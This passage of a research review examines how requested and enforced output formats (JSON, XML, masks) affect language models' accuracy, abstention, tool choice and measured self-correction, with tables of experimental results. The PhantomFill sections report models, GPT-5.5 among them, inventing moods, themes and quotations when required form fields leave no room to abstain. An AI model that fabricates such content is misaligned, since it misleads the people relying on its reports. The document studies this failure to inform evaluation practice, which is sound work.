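| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

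Enforcement raised the open models' share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but correct formatting didn't restore the lost accuracy. Adding worked examples or the grammar itself to the prompt didn't restore it either.

Requesting a format may lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Of the structured answers, 71% were shorter than the free answer to the same question, typically by about 160 tokens. When the format shortened or lengthened the answer most, models gave wrong answers to more than 40% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. That share was far lower when the length hardly changed. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because each model answered each question once with random sampling, and two free answers would sometimes disagree too.

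The loss also occurs on tasks without a single right answer. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other writing in LaTeX, a language model judge rated the results lower in nearly every comparison. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 51.5% to 37.8%. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the markup alone does not explain the lower ratings.

The three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, and they did better on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read samples of the puzzles that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast solved only in a structured format. In most of these, the free-form answer contained a real reasoning error, so the structure seems to have made the models work through the clues more carefully. A format request therefore need not reduce accuracy, but this evidence comes from only three models, all from their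 makers' cheaper ranges.

GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell sharply when the software enforced any format other than JSON. On the mathematics problems, enforcing XML lowered it from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars. The decoder was clearly the cause for this model, since the same request without enforcement lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points.

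### A larger cost from the mask

Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MATH-500 and reached the opposite conclusion. Across six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. Their 7B model scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 43.6% when the mask enforced it.

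The two papers' results differ less than their overall averages suggest. Both tested JSON on MATH-500, where the figures from Lee and colleagues imply that requesting the format lowered accuracy by about 7 points and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by about 4 more. The mask therefore accounts for over a third of the total loss. With SmolLM3-3B, enforcement alone lowered accuracy by 10.9 points. The overall average of 1.6 points includes many combinations in which the mask had little effect or helped.

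Scoring explains some of the remaining difference in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues counted a masked output as correct only if it was also valid, but judged unmasked outputs on the answer alone. This probably accounts for only a few points, because 91% to 98% of the masked outputs in a related run were valid. How a grader recognizes correct answers could matter more. Lee and colleagues first used a fixed program to extract answers on MATH-500, but it often missed correct ones inside structured outputs. When they replaced it with a language model as judge, the average loss on that test fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

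Reddy and colleagues also used older models, the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, which may have been trained on less JSON than the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models in the other experiment. Neither group tested the other's models, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the difference in models explains.

### Letting the model reason first

Both groups recommend letting the model reason before the format applies, though they disagree about the cause. Reddy and colleagues tested the draft-first method from the algebra example on whole problem sets. In the second step, the model sees both the question and its free draft, and the mask applies only to the JSON object. In the table, an output counts as correct only if it is also valid, except in the last column, which shows how often the draft had the right answer.

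| Model size | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft then mask | MATH-500, mask only | MATH-500, draft then mask | MATH-500, draft alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 24.6% |
| 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% | 45.6% |
| 3B | 73.2% | 84.5% | 33.4% | 46.8% | 54.2% |
| 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| 8B | 80.9% | 83.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% | 76.0% |

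Drafting helped every model on both sets, and it helped the two smallest most on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The second step mostly copies the draft. In tests on four of the models, it preserved between 73% and 84% of correct drafts and corrected at most 3.3% of wrong ones. A developer who wants better results therefore needs a better draft, and can often use a smaller model for the second step.

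Part of the gain comes from generating more text. When the researchers held total tokens equal, the 1B model still improved from 6.4% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but the 1.5B model improved only from 14.0% to 17.4%. With drafts of at most 256 tokens, the 8B model gained less than a percentage point. The extra time in batch processing was modest, about 13% for the 7B model.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-pass method and also tried "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before writing its visible answer. Across 72 comparisons with the open models, two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 and reduced it in 2, while thinking improved it in 43 and reduced it in 11. Thinking seems to work because the format request has little effect on the scratchpad, where at most 3% of sentences mentioned anything about formatting. Thinking didn't help when models had to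 write in LaTeX, but two passes recovered about half the accuracy that Qwen3-8B lost to that format.

A single pass can be enough if the software delays the mask. *Constrained Decoding* tests a method that lets the model reason in prose and switches the mask on only when the model would otherwise end its reply. The model then writes a short JSON object containing the answer, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. On a puzzle that asks for the last letter of each of four names, Llama3-8B scored 71.0% this way. It scored 2.0% when it had to put everything inside an enforced JSON object, even though the object had a field for reasoning. SmolLM3-3B scored 63.4% with free reasoning and 0.2% inside JSON. Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON, scoring 79.6% compared with 76.4% for free reasoning. Some models can evidently reason well inside a JSON field, but a developer can't assume that a particular model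 will.

A mask can lower accuracy even when the model reasons freely first. Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. It scored 63.2% on MATH-500 without a required format, but 51.2% when the mask applied only to the answer that followed its reasoning. When a second small model wrote the JSON from the first model's draft, the score was 62.6%. This is one model on one test, but it suggests that some models trained mainly to reason are poor at writing in a required format, even when they have already found the answer.

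### How scoring changes the verdict

A model's score can depend more on how malformed answers are scored than on whether its answers are correct. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer GSM8K questions in JSON. It gave the right answer 95.7% of the time but wrapped every JSON object in Markdown code fences, which a strict parser rejects. Its score was therefore 0% when answers had to be both correct and parseable.

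A few lines of code could remove the marks, so a score of 0% is a poor measure of the model's usefulness to a developer willing to write that code. Such a low starting score also makes any remedy look very effective. Galeone and colleagues used their own optimization tool to refine a prompt automatically over several rounds. The refined prompt raised the score from 0% to 95.2%, which is roughly the underlying accuracy the model already had.

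The same thing happens with masking. In *Constrained Decoding*, enforcement and a simple rule about the answer's type raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0% to 86.7%. Without the mask, only 0.2% of its outputs parsed. Galeone and colleagues found that this model, too, always wraps its JSON in code fences, so the gain probably came more from making outputs parseable than from better arithmetic.

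*The Constraint Tax* reports both kinds of score for the same outputs. It tests three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on short synthetic problems, such as counting balls in a box. One set of runs requested JSON without enforcing it, and the other enforced a JSON object that could contain only the answer.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct, whether or not valid | 19.7% | 11.0% |
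| Correct and valid | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement nearly halved accuracy if correct answers in broken JSON are counted, but made little difference if they aren't. Whether to count them depends on whether the program that receives the output could have recovered the answer. Without enforcement, 32.2% of answers to the arithmetic problems were correct but only 3.3% were both correct and valid, probably because the models tended to get the sum right when they wrote out their working, which broke the format. Enforcement raised the 3.3% to 5.3%.

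The measure in the last row, unlike the first two, doesn't depend on whether broken JSON earns credit. Nearly nine in ten enforced outputs were well-formed objects with a wrong answer, and a program that checks only the format would have accepted all of them.

### Valid objects with the wrong content

Enforcement can also improve the content of small models' answers. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting details from a receipt or calling a function with the right arguments. Enforcement brought every model to 100% validity. The table shows average content scores out of 1, with enforcement by the XGrammar library.

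| | Valid without mask | Content without mask | Content with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 14 tasks per model, a single task can move the average by up to 0.07, so small differences mean little. The individual failures are more informative. On the receipt task, two models read the prices correctly but wrote them as text ("4.98" in quotation marks, or with a dollar sign) where the schema required a number. When the mask blocked the quotation mark, the models wrote the number instead, and their scores rose from 0 to 1.

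Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the first, with or without the mask. The output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Requiring two calls would have forced a second one, but not necessarily a sensible one. Under the mask, Llama 3.2 1B made both calls. Its email body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", but it got full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

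Chavan's tasks mostly involve copying information into fields, while most of the problems in *The Constraint Tax* require a short calculation, which the enforced format left no room for. This difference explains much of why models of similar size gained accuracy in one experiment and lost it in the other. Even within *The Constraint Tax*, SmolLM2-1.7B did better with enforcement, because it was so bad at producing JSON without it. Its accuracy also depended on which software did the masking, though the two Qwen models' results didn't.

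In one task in *The Constraint Tax*, a 1.5B model filled in 200 calendar entries with and without the mask. All the entries were valid in both cases, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, the only error was the length of the meeting. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would have accepted.

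The soundness proof described earlier rules out the mask as the sole cause, because masking can't make correct outputs less likely if the prompt stays the same and the unmasked outputs already obey the enforced grammar. The prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't name the required fields, and a model could hardly have guessed them all 200 times out of 200, so the unmasked runs may have used a more detailed prompt. A grammar narrower than the schema, such as one that allowed only a particular spacing, could also have had this effect. Reddy and colleagues report a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. Their 14B model gave a correct and valid answer to 91.1% of the GSM8K problems when the prompt asked for JSON and to 86.4% with enforcement.

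The calendar result is therefore good evidence that a real setup can fail badly even when every output is valid, though it is weak evidence of how much masking reduces accuracy in general.

### Training the model under the constraint

If the problem is that models handle enforced formats badly, training might fix it. Tuccio and colleagues tried this with GrammarRL, the method described earlier that trains a model on its own masked outputs. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into glosses (written labels for the signs of a sign language), sorting scientific papers into fields, and finding the names of people, places and organizations in text.

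The method addresses a problem in masked decoding, where word choices that are each locally reasonable can combine into the wrong meaning. Suppose a model would freely call a product launch a "great success", but "great" isn't in the permitted vocabulary. The likeliest permitted word might be "real", and the likeliest permitted word after that might be "disaster", which reverses the meaning. After training, the model can start with a permitted word that has a sensible continuation, such as "major".

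Training does not require correct answers, because the reward comes from the original model. The reward combines the likelihood of the output with how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The original model scores outputs without the mask, because renormalizing can give a high probability to a word that was very unlikely before masking. Training on either part of the reward alone could leave the model worse than before. Likelihood favors generic outputs that would fit almost any input, and the reconstruction part penalizes them.

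Training with both parts improved ordinary masked decoding by 9.8 points on average. The largest gain was 22.8 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. On two of the three tasks, the trained models matched or outperformed beam search, which needs more computation per answer because it keeps several candidate texts at each step.

These results show that a model can learn to work within a particular grammar, but not whether training can remove the losses in mathematics, because none of the tasks requires much reasoning. Similar training may explain why the newer commercial models did so well with JSON, although Lee and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the cause was specific training, general training or scale. GPT-5.4 nano's collapse on XML is a reason to test each grammar separately.

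### When enforcement is harmless, helpful or costly

*Constrained Decoding* sorts the cases most clearly because it keeps the prompt the same and adds restrictions one at a time. It tests eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters and counts an answer as wrong if it doesn't parse.

The first restriction enforces only the format and allows any text as the answer. It does no harm when the model already follows the format. On the four-name puzzle, Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% with and without it. It helps a lot when a model often breaks the format. Qwen3.5-9B went from 23.1% to 86.7%, again largely because its answers became readable.

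The second restriction adds a known fact about the answer, that it must have exactly four letters. This improved the content of the answers as well as their format. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then wrote "oya". With the restriction, it couldn't stop after three letters and wrote "oyaa". When Llama3-8B reasoned in prose first, the format restriction didn't improve its accuracy, but this one raised it from 53.6% to 71.0%. The model still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, and because those answers now have four letters too, a program can no longer catch them by checking length.

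Enforcement helps most when a format is unfamiliar to the model and the program reading the output can't use anything else. Reddy and colleagues asked models to translate logic problems into a formal notation that a theorem prover could read. With prompts alone, no model did this correctly more than 1% of the time. Masking raised accuracy to between 15% and 23%, and drafting first raised it to between 18% and 32%.

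The third restriction in *Constrained Decoding* forces the reasoning itself to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. A rule about reasoning can exclude the approach that would have worked, and developers rarely know that approach in advance.

Enforcement also hurts performance when the mask and the prompt conflict. Another test in *Constrained Decoding* prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points for all four models, although each could label the reviews well. Galeone and colleagues enforced JSON on three models without asking for it in the prompt, and scores on GSM8K ranged from 15% to 52%. More than half of Gemma 2 9B's outputs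 in this condition were exact duplicates of one another. Lee and colleagues left this condition out of their experiment because it produced incoherent text.

How much enforcing a format slows a model down depends mostly on the software. Galeone and colleagues found that enforcement made answers 3.6 to 8.2 times slower. Chavan measured a slowdown of less than 4% with XGrammar. In the same tests, an older library slowed most models by 9% to 13% and also needed several seconds to prepare each new schema.

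Enforcement should therefore do little harm if the prompt describes the format, the grammar accepts every form of answer the program could use, and the model finishes reasoning before the mask is applied. The risk grows when the mask covers the reasoning, especially with a small model or a grammar other than JSON. *The Constraint Tax* recommends running the same task with JSON requested but not enforced before turning on enforcement, and tracking valid but wrong outputs separately from invalid ones. Such a test would have revealed the calendar failure immediately, but a dashboard that recorded only validity would have missed it because every output was valid.

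## Experiments on what repaired outputs conceal

The questions in the accuracy experiments all had right answers. When a question has no answer, the model should abstain, but a required format may leave no valid way to do so. An evaluator who sees only the finished output can then mistake an invented answer for a real one. A subtler mistake is to credit a model with better judgment when its answers have only become more readable.

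### Forms about things nobody knows

The earlier example of the customer whose call nobody transcribed comes from Usman's PhantomFill experiment, but most of the experiment uses social media posts. The model is given 40 posts, each with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. It has to describe how people reacted. Any specific description is invented, because the input contains no evidence about the reaction.

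Thirteen models answered the same question about the same posts in three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose
- a JSON form in which every field accepts either "insufficient evidence" or an empty value
- a JSON form with required fields, including a mood chosen from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation

The prompt specified the forms, but no mask enforced them, so a model could still refuse by writing prose. The table shows how often each model invented an answer, usually out of 40 trials.

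| | Prose | Form with an opt-out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
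| Qwen3.5 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The effect was clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in only one of 40 trials when it answered in prose, but did so every time when it had to fill in required fields. In the other prose trials, it pointed out that it had no reply data. With required fields, it reported, for instance, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

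### How much the form is to blame

The large jump in invented answers reported in the headline occurred in only one of the thirteen models, GPT-5.5. Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination fits that model well but the others much less. The nine open models already invented answers in 91% of the prose trials on average, so the form could hardly make them worse. The largest increase among them was for Gemma 4 E4B, from 65% to 100%. Claude Sonnet did about equally badly in every format. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 55% in prose to zero with required fields, because it refused to fill in the form all 40 times and explained why in prose.

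The last column also measures how often a model completed the form correctly, which is narrower than honesty. A correctly completed form has to name a mood, so the scoring program counts every one as an invention. Usman also ran five of the open models with a mask that enforced the required fields, and they invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials. That result was almost guaranteed, because the mask had removed every other valid response.

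The prose figures are less certain than the others because they rely on a language model's judgments. A second judge agreed in 93% of cases. The prose rate probably depends on the wording of the task. In an earlier version, models invented answers in only 39% of prose trials, and an instruction not to guess at people's feelings cut this to 4%.

When the form had required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though Usman ran only ten trials per model. Phi-4 responded to the instruction by leaving every field empty. A team that relies on a prompt to prevent guessing should retest it after switching to JSON.

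### Closed lists and free text

The customer-service version of the test shows which fields cause the trouble. GPT-5.5 filled in forms for 20 support tickets whose calls nobody had transcribed. It invented a value for the customer's mood on all 20, typically "frustrated", which it inferred from the ticket's high priority and the three previous contacts. It invented complaints on 3 of the 20. It never invented a quotation, and wrote "no quote available" in that field instead. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard, which doesn't match this result.)

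The difference comes from the valid sets. A text field accepts any string, so the model can write that there is nothing to report. With a closed list, it can do that only if the designer included a value for it. If the only values are "satisfied", "neutral" and "frustrated", every valid choice, including "neutral", makes a claim about the customer.

Usman's main measure counts a form as invented if it contains an invented mood, even when the quotation field indicates that no quotation exists. A person reading the ticket might notice this and distrust the mood. But companies have moods chosen from a fixed list largely so that software can count them, and a chart of customer moods would include all 20 tickets.

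A free-text field doesn't force a model to invent an answer, but a format check can't establish whether the text contains anything useful. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tests a schema for recording how an organization reached a decision. The schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer ten basic questions about the decision were empty. Of 164 defects planted in complete records, the format check caught 51, all of them deletions of a required field. It missed every field that was present but empty. Because the defects were artificial, the figures don't measure how often such checks fail on real records.

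### When an opt-out helps

The obvious remedy is to add "insufficient evidence" to every closed list, and how well this worked depended on the model. GPT-5.5 chose the option every time, and Claude Opus chose it in 91% of trials. Claude Haiku chose it in 42% of trials, Claude Sonnet in 10%, and most of the open models almost never.

Usman then enforced the form with the opt-out, so models had to return valid JSON but could abstain within it. Five open models invented an answer in every trial. They chose "insufficient evidence" 12 times, always in the field about how controversial the post was. Typically, a model reported a positive mood, three themes and a made-up quotation, then chose "insufficient evidence" for the controversy.

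Usman takes this pattern as a sign that the models notice the option and decline to use it when that would mean not giving an answer. A simpler explanation is that they don't recognize that evidence is missing. The same five models gave little sign of recognizing it in the prose trials, where they invented answers 82% to 100% of the time. Enforcement can't make them recognize it, because masking doesn't change which of the allowed options has the highest probability.

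Training may also contribute. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, argues that models learn to guess because most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. That would fit these results, but PhantomFill doesn't test causes. The opt-out is still worth adding because it takes one line of schema and worked well for two models, but it has to be tested on the model the developer plans to use. OpenAI's separate refusal signal can't replace it because that signal is meant for safety refusals.

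A model's behavior on one form is also a poor predictor of its behavior on another. Claude Sonnet invented a crowd's mood in 90% of trials with required fields, but never a customer's. On the support tickets, none of the three Claude models invented anything in any format. When Usman supplied the transcript, they and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly. When the fields were required and there was no transcript, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned its own small JSON object with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. That object also broke the schema, so a mask would have blocked it along with the prose, even though a program could be written to recognize it.

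### Declining to call a tool

Agents face a similar problem when they choose from a fixed list of tools, which are programs a model can call for tasks such as checking the weather or searching for flights. If no tool fits the request, the model should not call any. Developers often restrict small models to the names on the list because those models otherwise tend to produce text that matches no tool.

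Lee and colleagues left tool calls out of *The Format Tax*. A different researcher, Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured what the restriction does to abstention. The test used 200 user requests, each in two versions. One version listed ten tools, one of which fit the request. The other listed ten different tools that didn't fit, so the correct answer was "None", and the prompt told the model to give that answer when no tool applied. Three Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean under three conditions:

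- Free: the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- Stopped: generation ended after the first line.
- Restricted: the model had one line, and a mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

Five runs of each made 36,000 requests in total. "None" was always on the list, so abstaining was still possible under the restriction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | No tool fits: free | No tool fits: stopped | No tool fits: restricted | A tool fits: free | A tool fits: restricted |
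|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

The restriction clearly lowered abstention accuracy in four of the six rows, by as much as 29.5 points compared with free answers, and hardly changed it in the other two. Accuracy on requests that did need a tool rose in every row. Across both kinds of request, accuracy rose by 7.7 points on average, so a developer who tracked only the overall score would see an improvement even though most of the agents became worse at declining.

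Some of the gain in choosing tools comes from putting answers in a form that Lee's scoring program accepts. The 4B model's unrestricted answers often named several tools, which the program counted as wrong. Stopping the model after one line, without restricting what it wrote, raised its score in English from 12.9% to 66.6%.

### Stopping early and restricting the options

A grammar normally controls both which tokens a model can write and where the text ends, and the effects of these two controls can nearly cancel out. For the smallest model in Korean, abstention accuracy was 64.0% with free answers. Stopping after one line lowered it by 20 points, to 44.0%, and restricting the options then raised it by 19.5 points, to 63.5%. Comparing only the free answers with the restricted ones would miss both effects.

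In English, the same model lost 6 points from stopping and another 23.5 from the restriction. The two effects therefore don't reliably cancel out, and a single before-and-after figure can't show how large each one is. The earlier figure of 1.6 points for enforcement in *The Format Tax* also combines them.

Lee found that, compared with the stopped answers, the restriction turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, neither a tool nor "None". In no case among the 698 had the scoring program rejected a correct decision on a technicality.

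The title *Repair, Not Improvement* slightly overstates this result, because the other 153 answers had been readable but wrong, and the restriction improved those decisions. The accuracies in the table imply that it also turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into wrong answers. The five runs of each prompt were nearly identical, so the counts of repairs and new errors both exaggerate the number of separate cases. The 698 repairs probably come from about 140 distinct cases.

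Because the software always picked the likeliest token here, the soundness proof implies that the mask couldn't change an allowed answer the model would have written anyway. Barring ties and software quirks, the model must have written the lost abstentions in a form the mask didn't allow, such as a "None" that came after a few other words. When the mask blocked those words, the likeliest permitted token was often the start of a tool's name. Feasible mass helped predict which abstentions the mask would break for the two larger models, but not for the smallest.

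The prompts limit how far these numbers apply to real products, because Lee supplied them as plain text for the model to continue, whereas most products use a chat format. In plain text, 48.5% of the smallest model's unrestricted English answers were unreadable, compared with only 1.8% in a chat format, where a restriction would therefore have much less to repair. It might also break more abstentions there, because the models put even less probability on the permitted options. Lee didn't measure how the restriction affects accuracy in the chat format.

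### Self-correction, or answers that became readable

Readability can also distort measurements of self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its own work without outside help, and then gives a final answer. Researchers usually compare accuracy before and after the review. Each time, a program searches the model's text for the answer and marks the response wrong if it can't find one. The review therefore gives the model another chance to write its answer in a form the program can read.

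Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = changed answers + newly readable answers − newly unreadable answers.

"Changed answers" covers questions where the program could read both the first and the final answer. It is the share that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong. "Newly readable" is the share with an unreadable first answer and a right final one, and "newly unreadable" is the share with a right first answer and an unreadable final one. If neither answer is readable, the question counts as wrong both times and contributes nothing. Every question belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the sum is exact.

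The results for Qwen3.5-2B on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, show how much this can matter.

| | Net change in correct answers | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | −7 | −2.3 |
| Newly readable answers | +32 | +10.7 |
| Newly unreadable answers | −1 | −0.3 |
| Total | +24 | +8.0 |

Self-correction improved accuracy by 8 points on the usual measure, but the whole gain came from questions where the program could not read the first answer. Where it could read both answers, the review made the model slightly less accurate.

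The model could have changed its mind on those 32 questions while also fixing the format, so this split alone doesn't prove that its reasoning stayed the same. To check, Chen and colleagues took the text the model had already written before and after the review, added "Final answer (a single letter):" to each, and used a mask to make the model write one of the answer letters. With every answer readable, the gain of 24 questions became a loss of 1. If the review had improved the reasoning, the final answers should still have been better than the first ones.

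They call the size of this shift "closure". The original total of +24 was 31 questions away from the −7 due to changed answers. The new total of −1 was 6 away, so the mask closed 25/31 of the gap, or 81%.

The paper reports a median closure of 71% across eight combinations of model and test in which at least 8% of first answers were unreadable. Only six combinations in its results table meet that threshold. Their median is also 71%, with a range from 55% to 85%. The two combinations that the paper describes as closing completely fall below the threshold. All six that qualify use multiple-choice tests.

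These results don't show that 71% of self-correction is an illusion, because asking for a letter makes the model produce a new answer, which may differ from the one it would have given in its original text. A sizable gain also remained in some cases. Qwen3.5-9B's apparent improvement on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, while changed answers accounted for only 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the review improved some of the reasoning on questions with unreadable first answers or the forced letter introduced differences of its own.

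Changing the prompts gave more direct evidence that readability can create an apparent effect in either direction. The original prompts marked the place for the answer with a placeholder, which models sometimes copied instead of filling in. They also led models to write long reviews that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Self-correction seemed to lower Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by 6.8 points with these prompts and to raise it by 1 point with clearer ones. Changed answers contributed −0.3 points in both cases.

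The researchers also took the unreadable first answers from the original runs, added only "Therefore, my final answer is", and let the model continue. This produced a correct answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the full review. The model had often done enough work to answer but hadn't reached the end.

The same problem appeared in Hy3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Tencent. Its MMLU score rose 27.5 points after self-correction, but the entire gain came from answers that had become readable. The test was incomplete, and nearly half of the first answers were unreadable, so the result is weak evidence about the model's ability to correct itself. It is still a good reason to be cautious about the usual measure.

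Models sometimes change their answers in ways that raise or lower accuracy. Changed answers gave Qwen3.5-4B a real gain of 3 points on TriviaQA, a test with short factual answers. The two smallest models also often changed readable answers, but this usually lowered their accuracy.

### Critiques written on a form

One way to make self-correction more systematic is to force the model to write its critique in a fixed format. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tried this with Qwen3-8B on 100 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model was told only that it had failed. It then had to choose one of five error categories and write a rule for the next attempt, with a mask enforcing the format. In the comparison version, the model wrote its critique freely.

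Every critique could be made to fit the form, but the critiques didn't help. Accuracy was 38% with the form and 50% without it. With the form, 23 questions went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Zhou had also chosen 55 of the questions because the version without the form could solve them after at least one failed attempt, which probably gave that version an advantage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the form didn't help than that it did harm.

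Of 100 first critiques, 96 attributed the failure to the format of the model's answer, and on 58 questions the model repeated that diagnosis through every attempt it was allowed. Other categories, such as looking in the wrong paragraph or making a faulty inference, rarely appeared. All the critiques would still have passed a check that they contained a permitted category and a rule.

Zhou attributes this to the effort of satisfying strict formatting rules, but the grading could also explain it. The grader required an exact match and rejected "Three" when the expected answer was "three centuries", so some of the diagnoses of a formatting error were correct. In its free critique on that question, the model recognized that its answer was right but badly worded, then gave the same answer again. With the form, the model wrote a rule to answer "Three centuries", which the grader accepted. This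 counts as a successful self-correction, though the model had found the right fact on its first attempt.

### What an evaluator has to log

An evaluator who has only the final outputs can't separate these cases, so the most important thing to keep is the raw output from before any repair. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fact-checking system built on an open 9B model. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found a sentence that contradicted the claim and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported this verdict, a validation rule changed it to "not enough information".

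In one set of tests, Pavlíček and colleagues' system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims, although it had found complete evidence for 33 of them. An evaluator who saw only the final verdicts would probably conclude that the search had failed, but the researchers could trace the errors because they had kept the intermediate records. The model itself had abstained on 15 of the 33, and validation rules had overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. A better model might fix the 15, but fixing the 18 requires changing the rules. In those 18 cases, the repair created abstentions that the model hadn't chosen, which is the reverse of PhantomFill.

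Masking leaves no raw output to save, so the evaluator needs unmasked runs like those *The Constraint Tax* recommends. Lee's experiment shows that the masked and unmasked runs must use the same prompt and stopping rule, or the comparison will mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the mask.

The log should also record whether a repair occurred and what it changed. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract information from documents, distinguishes a field with a value, a field the model explicitly left empty, and a field missing from the output. This lets an evaluator tell omitted facts from invented ones. If repair software fills a missing field with a default value, that distinction is lost, and the evaluator may blame the model for a value the software invented.

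The valid-but-wrong rate then shows how many errors get past the format check. Measuring it requires checking the content of a sample of outputs, including some for questions that have no answer. The rate also depends on the denominator. *EviBench* (2026), a test of how models interpret product information, calculates its hallucination rate only over outputs that fit the schema, and reports the share that fit beside it. That share is needed because a model could lower its hallucination rate by breaking the format whenever it was unsure. Claude Haiku would have no hallucination rate on PhantomFill's required form, because it produced no valid outputs.

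Repair changes this denominator by making more outputs valid, so a comparison before and after repair should use all requests. The evaluator can then split the requests as Chen and colleagues did for self-correction. If the new correct answers come from requests whose raw outputs were unreadable, the system has gained from repair. To show that the system's decisions have improved, the evaluator has to use requests whose answers were readable both before and after repair.

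## Experiments on agents trained behind a shield

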